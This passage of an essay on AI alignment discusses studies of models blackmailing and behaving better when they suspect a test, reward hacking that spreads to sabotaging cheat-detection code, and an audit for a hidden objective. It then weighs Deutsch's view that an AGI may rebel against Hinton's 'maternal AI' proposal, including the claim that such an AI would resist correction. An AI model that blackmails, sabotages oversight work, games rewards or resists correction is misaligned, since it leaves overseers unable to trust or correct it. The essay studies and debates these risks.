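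The researchers designed the story to make blackmail the obvious way out, so these figures don't predict how often an AI would resort to blackmail at work. The difference between the figures is more informative. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, developers who select the best-behaved models may partly be selecting those best at recognising tests.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that after it let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, the model went on to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not in tasks where it acted on its own. The researchers prevented most of the harmful behavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.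 This apparently worked because the model no longer learned to connect cheating with being bad. So developers can influence what a model learns from training, but they don't always know in advance what that will be.

Inspecting a model might reveal what tests miss. In another 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the software that scores AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal activity and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and didn't find it. A border official who interviews an immigrant is in the fourth team's position. The experiment is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model wasn't superhuman.

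Deutsch rejects training an AGI to have particular goals. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not carrying them out. In his 2019 essay, he compares making an AGI that must obey to raising a child who cannot choose her own path, and says such an AGI would be entitled to rebel. He would give AGIs full human rights and bring them up as members of an open society. He expects most would then turn out decent, as most people do.

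This makes his views less reassuring together than separately. If he is right that humans can understand an AGI's ideas, they might be able to argue with it as equals. But if it chooses its own goals, having built it gives them little control over what those goals will be. Even human children often grow up to reject what their parents taught them.

### The mother and the baby

Hinton also compares AI and humans to parents and children, but he makes humans the children. In 2025, he told people to ask a chicken what life is like beneath a higher intelligence. He offered a more hopeful comparison in a speech at a Las Vegas conference that August (Fortune, 2025). He argued that any smart AI would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, so people should make it care about them as a mother cares about her baby, instead of trying to dominate it. He said a baby and its mother are the only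 example he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one.

One tropical fungus has no intelligence, but it can interfere with an ant from inside. It makes the ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus grows out of its body. Developers can likewise alter an AI's internal workings without being cleverer than it is. But they would have to do so before the AI could stop them, whereas evolution had a very long time to perfect the fungus.

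A baby's influence over its mother depends on what evolution put into her. Hinton told Zhao that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for looking after it, and that she genuinely cares about it. A baby carries its mother's genes, so mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants, and the tendency to neglect became rarer. An AI's success has no comparable connection to human survival. A company that sells AI makes money when customers like the product, but that connection is weaker and could disappear if AIs no longer needed customers.

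In Hinton's proposal, humans are in the baby's position, but unlike a baby, they also have to build the mother, as evolution did. Evolution worked over many millions of years and countless mothers, with no deadline, whereas developers would have to succeed before the AI became too powerful to correct. The comparison shows that a more capable being can care about a less capable one, but not how to bring that about on purpose.

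Adoptive parents can love a child who shares none of their recent ancestry, which is encouraging because it shows that care can extend well beyond the relatives for whom it evolved. But care can also be misdirected. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick begs loudly enough. An AI that learned to respond to signs of human happiness might similarly care about the signs rather than the happiness, even when no human had produced them.

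Hinton describes a mother's care as unconditional, which is nearly true of many human mothers but not of mothers in general. Hamsters sometimes eat part of a large litter, and in hard times some human parents have abandoned babies they couldn't feed. A mother also doesn't care as much about other people's children as about her own. If an AI treated its company's owners, or the people of one country, as its babies, it would care less about everyone else.

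Hinton's choice of a mother as the model has annoyed some critics. TechCentral.ie objects that it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and adds that the real divide is between the small, privileged group that builds AI and everyone else. The first objection is fair but easy to meet, since fathers care for babies too, and Hinton could say "parent" without changing the argument. The second is more important because the people who build AI would decide whom it cares about. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Hinton by calling for built-in guardrails, according to The Decoder. Developers would need some way to check that an AI really had the guardrails or maternal feelings they had tried to build in.

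Hinton expects a caring AI to stay that way even if it could rewrite its own code. He says most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the child. That is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that cares about the wrong thing. If developers made a small mistake and the AI came to care about humans being calm rather than free, it would resist correction for the same reason a mother would. Hinton also told Zhao that it would take other AI mothers to control a rogue one, so he doesn't expect humans to be the ones correcting it by then.

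A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't really control her, even when everything goes well. She decides what it eats and where it lives, and she has it vaccinated even if it cries. Most parents accept this power partly because it is temporary, and they try to raise a child who will eventually manage without them. Humans might never become independent of a superhuman AI in this way, unless Deutsch is right that they could extend their own minds to match it.
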